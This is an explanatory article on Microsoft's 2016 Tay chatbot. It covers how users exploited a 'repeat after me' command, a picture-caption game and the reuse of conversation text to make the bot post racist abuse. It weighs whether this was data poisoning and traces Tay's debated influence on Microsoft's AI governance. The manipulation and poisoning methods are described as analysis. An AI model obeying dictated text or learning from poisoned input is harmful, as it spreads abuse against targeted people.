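# Microsoft's Tay chatbot and its influence on the company's AI governance

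## What was Tay, and how did it come to post abuse?

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American woman. Within hours, users had got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. Microsoft's leaders later described the episode as a lesson that shaped how the company governs AI. The lesson Microsoft could have drawn depends on what went wrong, and the company has never published a technical account of that.

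Microsoft Research and the team behind the Bing search engine built Tay, whose name stood for "thinking about you". People could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The developers built it mainly from anonymised public data that had been "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the project's web page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. A staff that included improvisational comedians wrote further material. In *Talking to Bots*, a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, Neff and Nagy (2016) write that the bot told jokes, shared horoscopes, played Two Truths and a Lie and commented on the selfies people sent it.

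Microsoft presented Tay as research into "conversational understanding", though one of its researchers told a reporter that the bot was really meant as entertainment. Tay was supposed to serve both purposes by learning from strangers' messages. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," Microsoft researcher Kati London said before the launch, in an interview for BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

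### The XiaoIce precedent

Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to do well. In 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that people there turned to XiaoIce for company after a break-up or a lost job. Its success led Microsoft to try the idea on young Americans. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) put XiaoIce's audience at 15 million people on the social network Weibo, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users, mainly on Weibo and WeChat.

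Neff and Nagy also give a rare outline of how XiaoIce works, drawing on its developers' writing. The system stores people's online exchanges as reusable "conversation scenarios". When a message arrives, it searches for scenarios that fit, ranks the possible answers and replies. XiaoIce's team claimed that known scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations. The designers deliberately made the system somewhat capricious and willing to take sides, on the theory that people want more than efficiency from a chat partner.

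Tay inherited this technology but ran in a different setting. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which already had a well-known harassment problem. On Twitter, anyone who got Tay to post something vile had an audience for it.

### From launch to withdrawal

| Date (2016) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March, morning | Tay posts its first tweet, a "hello world" greeting. Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for provocation, start a thread about it and begin baiting it. |
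| 23 March, late afternoon | A Twitter user finds that Tay will repeat whatever follows the words "repeat after me". Instructions reach 4chan within minutes. |
| Night of 23–24 March | Tay signs off with a tweet about needing sleep. Microsoft takes it offline and deletes many of its offensive tweets. |
| 24 March | Microsoft blames "a coordinated effort by some users" in a statement to the press. |
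| 25 March | Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologises on the company's blog. |
| 30 March | Microsoft switches Tay back on by accident during testing, then takes it down again. |

Sources differ slightly on how many tweets Tay posted. Neff and Nagy give more than 93,000, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives more than 95,000, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives over 96,000 in 16 hours. The highest figure is about 100 tweets a minute.

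Tay returned briefly on 30 March. It posted a few tweets about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop, telling its roughly 200,000 followers several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft had said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious users. It did not bring Tay back again, and released a more guarded successor, Zo, that December.

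### Three routes to an abusive post

The simplest way to make Tay post abuse was to type "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay then posted under its own name. Alex Kantrowitz, who covered the story for BuzzFeed News, told NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016) that people turned to this trick after leading questions failed to get bigoted answers, and that it produced some of the worst posts. Neff and Nagy record one exchange in which a user had Tay repeat a well-known white supremacist slogan. Repeating a sentence this way requires no learning, but a screenshot that left out the prompt made the words look like Tay's own.

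Users could get offensive posts in a similar way from a picture game, in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and posted a caption over it. BuzzFeed News showed that when users sent in a photograph of Hitler, Tay added a caption from its stock of cheerful slang. The result was offensive because of the face the users had chosen.

Other posts seem to have come from what users had said to Tay earlier. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, explained in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that the system took text from its conversations and reused it in personal replies and public tweets. Hammond thought the word "learning" overstated a statistical process of "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words", but that process could still carry an insult from one conversation into another.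 Tay also kept records of its chats to tailor its speech to each person, so someone who sent it abuse for an hour may have received replies in their own vocabulary.

Nobody outside Microsoft can establish where some of Tay's posts came from. Someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and it replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that it was made up. Neither question contained the offensive content of the reply. IEEE Spectrum takes the Gervais tweet as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was repeating it unprompted. That may be right, but a program that stitches together phrases from a large body of public text could link Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without any troll's help, because people often argue about the three together online. "It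 was made up" is also an ordinary answer to the question of whether something happened. If Tay picked its replies the way XiaoIce did, it could have taken that one from an unrelated conversation.

Nobody has published a count of how many abusive tweets came by each route. Microsoft had the logs and did not release them.

### Was it data poisoning?

Security catalogues now list Tay as an early case of data poisoning, which means corrupting a system's behaviour by feeding harmful material into the data it learns from. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a reference work by the American research organisation MITRE, defines the technique as tampering with the data a model uses or the labels on that data. Tay qualifies only if users' abuse entered the material it drew on and then changed what it posted to other people. Echoing a user's words does not by itself meet either condition.

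According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's entry on Tay, attackers used "repeat after me" to fill Tay's dataset with racist language, Tay's algorithms learned from it, and Tay then produced abuse unprompted in conversations with innocent users. The sourcing for this account is thin. An earlier version, on the *Case Studies Page* of a catalogue named the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, cites only Lee's apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" but did not identify it. At least one search of the surviving tweets, made within days of the shutdown, found many echoed phrases but none that Tay later produced unprompted.

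Kantrowitz and IEEE Spectrum both describe Tay's echo function as built in, though neither cites Microsoft for this. If Microsoft's developers wrote it as a fixed rule, the worst posts came from an ordinary software feature that somebody should have removed, and "poisoning" is the wrong word for them. If Tay picked up the habit of obeying the command from its conversations, learning was involved from the start. The blog post *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) examines rule files for ALICE, a free chatbot library from years earlier, and identifies hand-written rules matching the phrases "repeat after me" and "repeat this". In the public version of ALICE, typing "repeat this" and a phrase returned the phrase. The post infers that Tay used ALICE or something like it and that poor quality control had left the rule in place. The files show where such a rule could have come from, but not that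 Tay contained it.

A fixed rule still seems the likelier explanation, because the command worked reliably for many people and behavior learned from conversations tends to be less consistent. Tay's design left it open to poisoning, and some probably happened, but the public record does not show that poisoning caused the posts that made Tay notorious.

### Why the filters did not help

Tay had filters for some topics. When users brought up Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014, it gave a safe, canned answer. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a case study written for a Harvard course, notes that comparable subjects had no guardrail. Tay also gave near-identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) interpreted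 these as a sign that staff had begun editing the bot's output during the day.

This kind of filter sends a canned reply when a message matches a listed topic. Any other message goes to the bot's general reply system, which cannot recognize what is offensive. The filter therefore protects only against topics its makers foresaw. Tay denounced Gamergate, for example, but Neff and Nagy report that it also posted an obscene attack on the game developer Zoë Quinn, one of Gamergate's main targets. Staff may have added the Gamergate reply only after that tweet. Either way, a rule about the topic did not protect Quinn, whose name was not on the list.

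Tay apparently lacked a simple block on offensive words. Chatbot makers usually block words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), but Tay repeated such words freely. Fortune (2016) also saw no sign of automated filters on racial slurs and common expletives. These reports are hard to reconcile with Lee's statement that Microsoft had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", unless most of the filtering went into cleaning the training data before launch and into a short list of sensitive topics. Neither measure would have stopped users from dictating sentences for Tay to repeat.

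A word list would have caught the slurs but missed much of the other abuse. The white supremacist slogan and the reply about the Holocaust consist entirely of everyday words. Hammond objected that the obvious fixes would make Tay look smarter while it still "had no idea what it was saying". Hammond proposed giving the bot just enough knowledge to notice when someone is manipulating it, and having it name the user who taught it a "fact" whenever it repeats that fact in public.

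### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

In Microsoft's defence, Lee said that besides the filtering, the team had run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It then opened Tay to a wider public, from which it expected to learn more. Lee blamed what followed on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". He conceded "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility for not having foreseen it.

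The episode was less sophisticated than the word "attack" suggests. People on 4chan and a sister site, 8chan, coordinated by swapping screenshots and instructions, but they only had to type three words and then a sentence. A user had stumbled on this technique within a day, and a stress test that included a few teenagers with time to experiment might well have found it too.

An earlier chatbot had gone wrong in much the same way as Tay. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by the developer Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. Garvan's bot also learned from its conversations, and its problems began once the game became popular on the forum Reddit.

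The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the fullest version of the charge in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Errors in ordinary software can be traced to a cause because the code doesn't change after release, but learning software keeps changing, and its developers cannot be confident how it will behave. They conclude that learning software always has the sort of vulnerability Lee described. They argue that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and that although Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular abuse, it should have expected Tay to behave in some unforeseen way and reduced the risk before launch.

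They say Microsoft could have reduced the risk by controlling what went into Tay, recruiting volunteers who knew they were taking part in an experiment, and varying the conditions one at a time. They argue that a university review board would probably have objected to the experiment as Microsoft ran it. At the very least, people should have monitored Tay for its first 24 hours, so that no offensive tweet reached the public and the trolls never learned whether they had succeeded. Nine people each reading a tweet every five seconds could have kept up with Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute, and Microsoft could also have slowed the bot down.

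How well the argument fits Tay depends on whether "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule, which remains unsettled. If it was, the worst posts did not come from software changing itself, and Tay is a weaker illustration of the paper's thesis than the paper suggests. That would not reflect any better on Microsoft, because an unpredictable learning system is hard to test, whereas routine testing is meant to catch a fixed command that makes a corporate account publish anything a stranger dictates.

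Writers also disagree about whether Lee's post accepted the blame or shifted it. Neff and Nagy read it as blaming users, which fits a common assumption that technology goes wrong when people don't use it as its makers intended. They found the same tendency among the public. In a sample of 1,000 tweets about the bot, one broad group of commenters saw Tay as a victim of human ugliness, and another saw it as a threat and an early sign of machines getting out of control. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying, because Tay's design and its users together produced its output.

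In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson supported Microsoft for taking full responsibility in the same post, at a time when some bot makers were denying that they answered for their bots at all. Bryson still thought that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because other bot makers already worked to a higher standard. One AI developer, Alex Champandard, had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for the images people make with it. Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Tay had already been made. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots, and 4 percent of its customers had built abusive ones, Bryson thought it would be fair to condemn those customers. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had encouraged the public to talk to, so in Bryson's view Microsoft was responsible for it.

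## What did Microsoft's leaders say Tay taught them?

Microsoft's leaders have drawn several lessons from Tay. In the week after the failure, they talked about malicious users and standards for bots. By 2017, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was talking about accountability. By 2023, the chief technology officer was calling Tay one of the events that prompted the company's work on responsible AI. Few of these statements tie Tay to a particular rule or committee.

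| Date | Speaker and audience | Lesson | Rule or body linked to Tay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2016 | Peter Lee, on the company blog | Anticipate malicious users, but keep learning in public | None |
| 30 March 2016 | Satya Nadella, to software developers | Bots must meet certain standards | Three standards for bots |
| September 2016 | Nadella, to a reporter | Protect the data AI learns from, and test it more carefully | Unspecified "design principles" |
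| February 2017 (email sent in 2016) | Nadella, to the Tay team | Keep going, without fear | None reported |
| September 2017 | Nadella, at a book launch in London | Take responsibility, foresee attacks, test | Unspecified "design principles" |
| July 2019 | Diana Kelley, to the technology press | Widen the team's knowledge | None reported |
| September 2019 | Brad Smith and Carol Ann Browne, to general readers | Cultures differ, and AI needs stronger safeguards | None reported |
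| February 2023 | Kevin Scott, to podcast listeners | Get serious about safety and ethics | The AI principles |
| August 2023 | Sarah Bird, to a business news site | Tay was an important experience | None |

### The first week

Peter Lee drew two lessons in his apology on Microsoft's blog, and they are in tension. He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. But he also wrote that the company could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that doing AI right means working with many people, "often in public forums". He wanted Microsoft to enter each forum cautiously and improve step by step. On this view, releasing Tay publicly was sound in principle, and Microsoft's mistake was missing one kind of attack. Lee did not propose a committee, a rule or a formal review before the next launch.

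The failure came at an awkward moment for Nadella, who was about to give a speech presenting chatbots as Microsoft's new direction. A Microsoft profile of Lili Cheng, who directed one of the company's experimental labs, describes her waking up days before the speech to find that Tay, one of her chatbots, had gone wrong. Nadella spoke on 30 March at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. He predicted that bots would replace apps in some situations, according to HeraldNet's *Microsoft committed to talking products*.

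Nadella told the developers that a bot should augment human experiences, be trustworthy, and be "inclusive and respectful". He said Tay "was not up to these marks" and that Microsoft would rework it. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* also reports that he praised Cortana, the company's voice assistant, for meeting these standards. He thus blamed Tay rather than chatbots in general, which suited a speech that offered developers new tools for building their own bots.

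Nadella's three standards were the closest anyone at Microsoft came to offering a rule that week, but he did not say who would check bots against them. It is also unclear whether he drew them up before or after Tay failed, so Tay may have illustrated them without inspiring them. His wish for technology that "gets the best of humanity, not the worst" closely follows the last line of Lee's apology, so the company had probably agreed on a common message by then.

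### Nadella's later versions

Nadella gave his most technical account six months later, in an interview with Quartz. He said one of his biggest lessons was that AI has to be "resilient to attacks". He compared what happened to Tay with a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it stops working. He used the term "corpus attack" for people polluting the text a system learns from.

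"Corpus attack" is another term for data poisoning. If Tay's worst posts came from a fixed "repeat after me" command, protecting the corpus would not have stopped them. Nadella presumably knew more about the cause than outsiders do, but he gave no details.

In the same interview, Nadella raised a question that Lee's apology had not addressed, which was whether a company should launch a bot on public data or try it on other data first "and watch". Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky made a similar point when they criticized Microsoft the following year. Nadella's question departed from Lee's insistence on learning in public, but he did not call the launch a mistake. He described Tay as a research prototype and complained that the media cycle left no distinction between a prototype and a finished product. He called the project "a great call" because it had grounded the company more firmly in its design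 principles.

In September 2016, Nadella seems to have meant "design principles" more as a shared sense of good design than as requirements that a product could fail. When the interviewer asked what Microsoft had done in concrete terms to make AI ethical and accountable, he answered that he wanted to lay out principles and make developers conscious of them, as the company had once done with user interfaces. He did not want to "keep a score card".

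In February 2017, USA Today published an email that Nadella had sent to the Tay team after the shutdown, telling them to keep going and that he was behind them. He drew a lesson about management, telling the newspaper that people who are afraid of being punished for mistakes do not innovate. According to a news report reposted by the blogger scherlund (2017), Nadella's encouragement helped Microsoft's AI staff move on from Tay to its successor, Zo. The email is good evidence of how Nadella treated the people responsible, because he wrote it to them at the time, but it is not evidence of any new safeguard.

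The emphasis shifted to accountability in September 2017, when Nadella was in London to launch his book *Hit Refresh*. He said of Tay, "One of the things that has really influenced our design principles is that episode," according to Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He said Microsoft had to "foresee these attacks" and find ways to test AI so that it does not lose control. Lee had stressed in 2016 that nobody could foresee every misuse, but Nadella now put foresight "first and foremost".

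This is Nadella's most direct claim that Tay changed how Microsoft works, but he did not say which principle had changed, or how. His reported remarks also do not connect Tay to Aether, the company's internal advisory committee on AI and ethics, which existed by then. *AI must be built with empathy*, Microsoft's report on the book's UK release, quotes him applying the point about accountability to any new technology. He may have been fitting Tay into an argument he was making on the book tour anyway.

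*Hit Refresh* does not discuss Tay, according to *Building tech as if people mattered*, Founding Fuel's review of the book. Nadella does include the principle that AI should be inclusive and respectful to everyone, one of the standards he had held Tay to at Build. But his example of how people shape an AI's behavior is Cortana. One version of the assistant gave angry answers to certain questions, and an employee with degrees in literature insisted that it stay calm. If Tay had been a main source of the principles, the book that presents them was a natural place to say so. But a chief executive writing for general readers has obvious reasons to prefer the Cortana story, so the omission weakens the London claim only a little.

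At a later event, Nadella warned that "the corpus of human data is full of biases" and called for tools to remove them from language models. ITPro's *Satya Nadella* describes this as a light reference to Tay, but that connection is the reporter's interpretation. Such bias also differs from sabotage because it is in the data before anyone tries to manipulate the model.

### Teams, cultures and Taylor Swift

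By 2019, the lessons Microsoft's leaders described had more to do with people. Diana Kelley, a chief technology officer in Microsoft's cybersecurity business, told ZDNet that July that learning from Tay had been important in "expanding that team's knowledge base". She described this as a kind of diversity the team gained through learning. Her remark implies that the developers had known too little about the people who would use Tay, which is a more self-critical explanation than blaming a coordinated attack. Her remark does not explain what the team did differently afterwards.

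The longest account by a senior executive appeared two months later in *Tools and Weapons*, a book by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Carol Ann Browne, a communications director at the company. It begins with a dispute over the name. While on vacation, Smith received an email from a Beverly Hills lawyer representing the singer Taylor Swift. The lawyer argued that "Tay" was closely associated with Swift and that using it for a chatbot broke federal and state law by creating a misleading connection to her. Microsoft's trademark lawyers disagreed, but the company did not want a fight, and Gizmodo reports that it immediately began discussing other names.

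Smith wrote that the name was "just the start of our problems". He and Browne compared Tay with XiaoIce, whose Chinese users typically spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to it about "their day, problems, hopes, and dreams". They wondered whether XiaoIce met a need in a society where children have no siblings. In the United States, people they called "pranksters" trained Tay to post racist abuse in little more than a day. Three years earlier, Lee had called such people attackers, a harsher term.

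Gizmodo presents the story mainly as one of "differing cultural practices" in the two countries. GeekWire reports that Smith also drew a lesson about the need for stronger AI safeguards. Neither outlet reports that Smith and Browne connected Tay with the founding of Aether, and it is unconfirmed whether the book does. If it does, that would be significant, because Smith co-founded the committee.

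Microsoft's leaders had made this cultural comparison before. Lee wrote in 2016 that Microsoft wanted to try a bot like XiaoIce in a "radically different cultural environment", and Nadella had told Quartz that "the social conversation in China is different". The comparison helps explain why Microsoft was overconfident, but it explains the failure itself less well. XiaoIce also ran on networks that were less public than Twitter, and Microsoft did not need to understand cultural differences to block a command that let strangers dictate Tay's posts. It also had reason to expect trolls in American culture, because Reddit users had spoiled a similar chatbot in 2014.

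### Tay as an origin story

Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, made the strongest claim. In a February 2023 interview with the podcast *Hard Fork*, he called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for Microsoft's work on responsible AI. He said the company concluded that it needed to "get serious" about safety and ethics, not that it should never build such a thing again. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) also reports him saying that since Tay the company had tried to articulate AI principles and build them into its work, and not only for marketing.

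The interview came out three days after Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Scott said colleagues had resisted the launch less than one might expect because Tay had already taught them "what muscle" to exercise. He was now citing Tay as a reason for confidence, though its lesson had originally been one of caution. Mollman goes further and suggests that Tay helped set Microsoft up for its partnership with OpenAI, but none of Scott's quoted remarks support that.

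Journalists have made stronger claims than executives in other cases, too. In August 2023 Sarah Bird, who led the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI work, called Tay "a very important learning experience in the company". In CTech's *Bird's eye view*, the reporter finishes her sentence by adding that the department was established as a result of Tay. Bird later discussed Tay and Bing Chat together as incidents to learn from in *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for Generative AI with Sarah Bird*, a TWIML AI podcast episode that Microsoft sponsored.

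In 2020, ITPro interviewed Natasha Crampton, the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules. The article, *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, describes the office's policies as safeguards against a repeat of Tay, but Crampton never mentions Tay in her quoted remarks. She comes closest when she says that Microsoft used to focus heavily on what its technology could do and now also tries to communicate its limits, but she was talking about what the company tells its customers.

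Smith and Crampton's own accounts of how the programme began give dates and institutions. In Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), published eight days before Scott's interview, Smith cited six years of work and the launch of Aether in 2017. That May, Crampton wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that the work had started "nearly seven years ago", which would be around the middle of 2016, a few months after Tay. The timing fits Scott's story, but it would fit any other cause active in 2016 equally well.

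### How much the recollections can prove

The statements from 2016 are the most useful evidence of what Microsoft's leaders thought at the time, because the company did not yet have much of a governance programme to explain or defend. In them, Lee and Nadella treated Tay mainly as a problem of hostile users, to be solved by anticipating abuse better, testing better and setting some general standards. Neither suggested that the company needed a new body to decide what it could release.

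Later statements show that people at Microsoft still remembered Tay, but they are weaker evidence of its effects. Scott was an executive at LinkedIn in March 2016 and became Microsoft's chief technology officer the following year, so he was passing on what colleagues remembered. Bird worked at Facebook from 2017 to 2019, while Microsoft was building much of the programme that CTech traces to Tay.

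Both of them were also speaking for a company that was selling a chatbot. It was useful for Microsoft to say that Tay had made it careful, and admitting a failure that everyone already knew about did little harm. But leaving Tay out could be just as useful, because an official history for customers and governments looks better if it starts with a committee of experts than with a bot that praised Hitler. The fact that Smith and Crampton date the programme without crediting Tay therefore does not show that Tay was unimportant.

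Eric Horvitz, who founded Aether with Smith, is better placed than Scott or Bird to explain why it exists. In *Aether Committee*, Horvitz writes that its purpose is to bring together experts from across Microsoft to recommend policies and practices for responsible AI. Tay could have prompted that, but so could many other things, and Scott's phrase "one of the catalyzing events" allows for other causes.

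## How much of Microsoft's AI governance can be traced to Tay?

When Microsoft released Tay, it had few internal processes for governing AI, according to ITPro. By 2020 it had a set of principles, an advisory committee, a review for risky applications and an office to write and enforce rules. The timing alone doesn't show that Tay influenced these changes. Better evidence comes from what the founders of these bodies wrote when explaining them, and from whether the resulting rules would have stopped Tay.

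### What Microsoft built

| Part | Date | What it does | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella's essay in Slate | June 2016 | Proposes six rules for AI | None |
| Aether | Founded 2016, at work by 2017 | Advises senior leaders and product teams | Advisory |
| Sensitive Uses review | Criteria 2017, formal programme 2019 | Examines high-risk applications before deployment | Can lead Microsoft to limit or refuse a project |
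| AI principles | Begun 2016, adopted 2018 | State six values | Depends on later rules |
| Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Sets company-wide rules and runs reviews | Binding inside Microsoft |
| Responsible AI Standard | 2019, revised 2022 and 2025–26 | Turns the principles into requirements | Binding on product teams |

Nadella's essay, "The Partnership of the Future", appeared three months after Tay. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reproduces its six rules. Under these rules, AI should assist humanity, be transparent, make work more efficient without destroying people's dignity, and protect privacy. It should also guard against bias and have "algorithmic accountability", so that people can undo unintended harm. Nadella offered the rules as goals for industry and society to debate, and they did not bind anyone at Microsoft.

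Sources disagree about when Aether began. Microsoft's 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI* gives 2016, while ITPro and some of Brad Smith's writing give 2017. Horvitz writes that he and Smith founded the committee in 2016, but he calls 2017 its first year. Probably they agreed to create it in 2016 and it started work the year after. Aether draws its members from research, engineering, law and policy, and sets up working groups on subjects such as bias, reliability and how people interact with AI. ITPro says it promoted "fairly vague principles" and could not make or enforce policy.

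Microsoft began drafting those principles in 2016 and published the final six in January 2018 in a book, *The Future Computed*. In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), Smith described accountability as the foundation for the others.

The Sensitive Uses review gave Aether more influence than its advisory status suggests. In 2017, an Aether working group proposed criteria for deciding which applications needed special scrutiny before deployment. A committee then studied each case, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. Difficult cases went to the full Aether committee and sometimes to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and their trade-offs. Horvitz writes that these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and restrict others. Smith dates the programme to 2019, when it moved to the new Office of Responsible AI.

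ITPro says Microsoft created that office in 2018, but Horvitz's date of 2019 is more credible because he was closely involved and ITPro itself reports that Natasha Crampton had led the office since July 2019. The office writes internal policy, trains staff and customers, handles sensitive cases and works on proposed laws.

Microsoft's main rulebook for AI is the Responsible AI Standard. *Achieving our mission*, part of the company's conduct standards, commits employees to following it when they build or deploy AI. This makes the Standard binding, unlike Aether's advice, although Microsoft wrote it and can change it. It was also slow to arrive. Crampton told ITPro in 2020 that her office had been piloting it for almost five months and expected to extend it to the whole company in 2021, five years after Tay.

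The delay weakens the idea that Tay shocked Microsoft into reform but does not refute it, because large companies often take years to respond to an embarrassment with new procedures. The delay also meant that Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016 without any of the formal reviews that executives would later associate with the lesson of Tay.

### Tay in the founding documents

The best documentary link is between Nadella's essay and his speech at Build, where he set three standards for bots and said Tay had not met them. The essay opens its argument with the same three ideas in the same order: human abilities combined with computing power, trust built into technology, and technology that is "inclusive and respectful to everyone". The standards he had applied to Tay therefore reappear in the text that ITPro describes as the genesis of Microsoft's current policies.

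This history goes back to the speech, but not necessarily to Tay, because the standards may predate the bot's failure. The essay doesn't mention Tay in its six rules or their introduction, and the rules are not especially well suited to preventing another Tay. They correspond fairly closely to five of the six principles Microsoft adopted in 2018. The exception is reliability and safety, the principle Tay most obviously violated. Nadella wrote that AI must detect new threats and that designers should plan for "the expected and the unexpected", but he put these remarks under trust and accountability. If he had drawn up the list mainly in response to Tay, he would probably have given resistance to manipulation its own rule.

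Nadella's remarks that week also suggest he had other concerns. Huddleston and Murray (2016), in *CEO Daily*, report that he called for "guidelines for the creators of AI" at the Aspen Ideas Festival when asked whether AI would eliminate jobs. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) summarizes the essay as a plan for people and robots to work together instead of competing. The public was then debating whether AI would take people's work or escape their control, and Nadella's essay would make sense as a reply to that debate even if Tay had never existed.

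Microsoft's 2020 statement does not mention Tay, although it traces the principles from 2016 to *The Future Computed* and explains both Aether and the office. Horvitz's history of Aether does not mention Tay either, though it covers individual projects and the committee's visit to the BBC. Whether *The Future Computed* mentions Tay is unconfirmed. In his foreword to *Governing AI*, Smith credits Nadella's essay with setting the company's course. His example of technology going wrong is social media, which people praised for spreading democracy during the Arab Spring and others later used against democracy.

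ITPro makes the opposite case, calling Tay a "wake-up call" and presenting the essay as a direct response to it, but this is the reporter's interpretation. The available accounts of Aether's founding do not connect it to Tay. The founders' silence does not rule out a link, but any case for one has to rely on what executives said years later.

### Putting Tay through a Sensitive Uses review

Under Horvitz's definition, an application needs a Sensitive Uses review if its use or misuse has a "significant probability" of causing one of three kinds of harm. The mention of misuse would have mattered in a review of Tay before its launch, because Microsoft did not intend the chatbot to abuse anyone.

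**Serious physical or psychological injury.** Tay could not hurt anyone physically, but it posted an obscene attack on Zoë Quinn, already the target of a harassment campaign. A bot that joins such a campaign in front of a large audience could do psychological harm. A reviewer familiar with harassment on Twitter might have raised this risk, though one who saw only a bot that told jokes and read horoscopes might not have. A single insult from a chatbot probably falls short of "significant" injury.

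The criterion on legal position or life opportunities covers systems that affect things like a person's immigration status or their access to credit, work, housing or healthcare. Tay made no decisions about these, so the criterion would not have applied to it.

Horvitz's list of rights begins with human dignity and includes freedom from discrimination, and Tay's racist and antisemitic posts were an affront to both. But the human rights criterion asks whether a system would restrict, infringe or undermine people's ability to realize their rights, and a chatbot's insults are less likely to meet that test. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a camera system in a public space that could discourage people from assembling. Even so, human rights would have been the best reason to send Tay for review if anyone had predicted what users would make it post.

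The 2026 version of the criteria applies to "foreseeable use or misuse", but Peter Lee conceded in his apology that his team had not foreseen the attack on Tay. If the same team had decided whether Tay needed a review, it could honestly have answered no to all three questions.

The criteria sort applications by how much harm they could do, regardless of how they work. A criterion based on Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's argument about learning software would require review of any bot that learns from the public, however trivial its purpose. Tay would have needed review under that criterion even if nobody had predicted that it would post racist tweets.

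A review might not have found the fault anyway. The committee discusses a case and writes guidance, so it could have recommended a smaller launch or better filters, either of which would have helped. But someone had to try to make the bot misbehave to discover that "repeat after me" let strangers dictate Tay's posts.

### Rules closer to Tay's failure

Microsoft's advice for people who build bots matches Tay's failures much more closely. In November 2018, Lili Cheng, whose lab had worked on Tay, announced the company's ten guidelines for conversational AI. Under these guidelines, developers should make bots respect cultural norms and guard against misuse. They should keep a bot to its purpose where they can, so that one built to take pizza orders does not discuss race or religion. They should also use filters to detect offensive input, and hand the conversation to a person when the bot cannot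 handle it.

Each of these measures addresses a weakness in Tay, which talked to anyone about nearly anything, apparently lacked a basic block on offensive words, and posted without human review. This match and Cheng's involvement make Tay a more plausible influence on these guidelines than on the Sensitive Uses criteria. But Microsoft offered the guidelines as recommendations, which developers could ignore.

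In its 2019 security guidance, Microsoft told engineers who assess threats to AI systems to assume that someone may have tampered with their training data, and to learn how to detect malicious entries. A year later, its security staff helped MITRE and other organizations create the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Here the connection to Tay is explicit, because the catalogue lists the chatbot as a case of data poisoning. In 2016, though, this guidance would have helped only against abuse that Tay had learned from users, not against a fixed "repeat after me" command.

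### Other causes

Horvitz had worked on the social effects of AI for years before Tay. As president of the main American association of AI researchers, he convened a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009, and in 2014 he launched a study at Stanford University meant to continue for a century. Aether resembles those projects, with its expert working groups and special studies of new technology. A company reacting mainly to Tay might have started with a team of testers. Tay may have made it easier for Horvitz to persuade other executives that Microsoft needed such a committee, but he already had the idea of gathering experts to think about AI's consequences.

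Other technology companies were also working on AI governance. In September 2016 Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind and IBM announced the Partnership on AI, an organization for developing good practice, which Horvitz helped lead. Google published its own AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project. Google had not had a failure like Tay, which suggests that Microsoft would probably have adopted some principles by then even without Tay.

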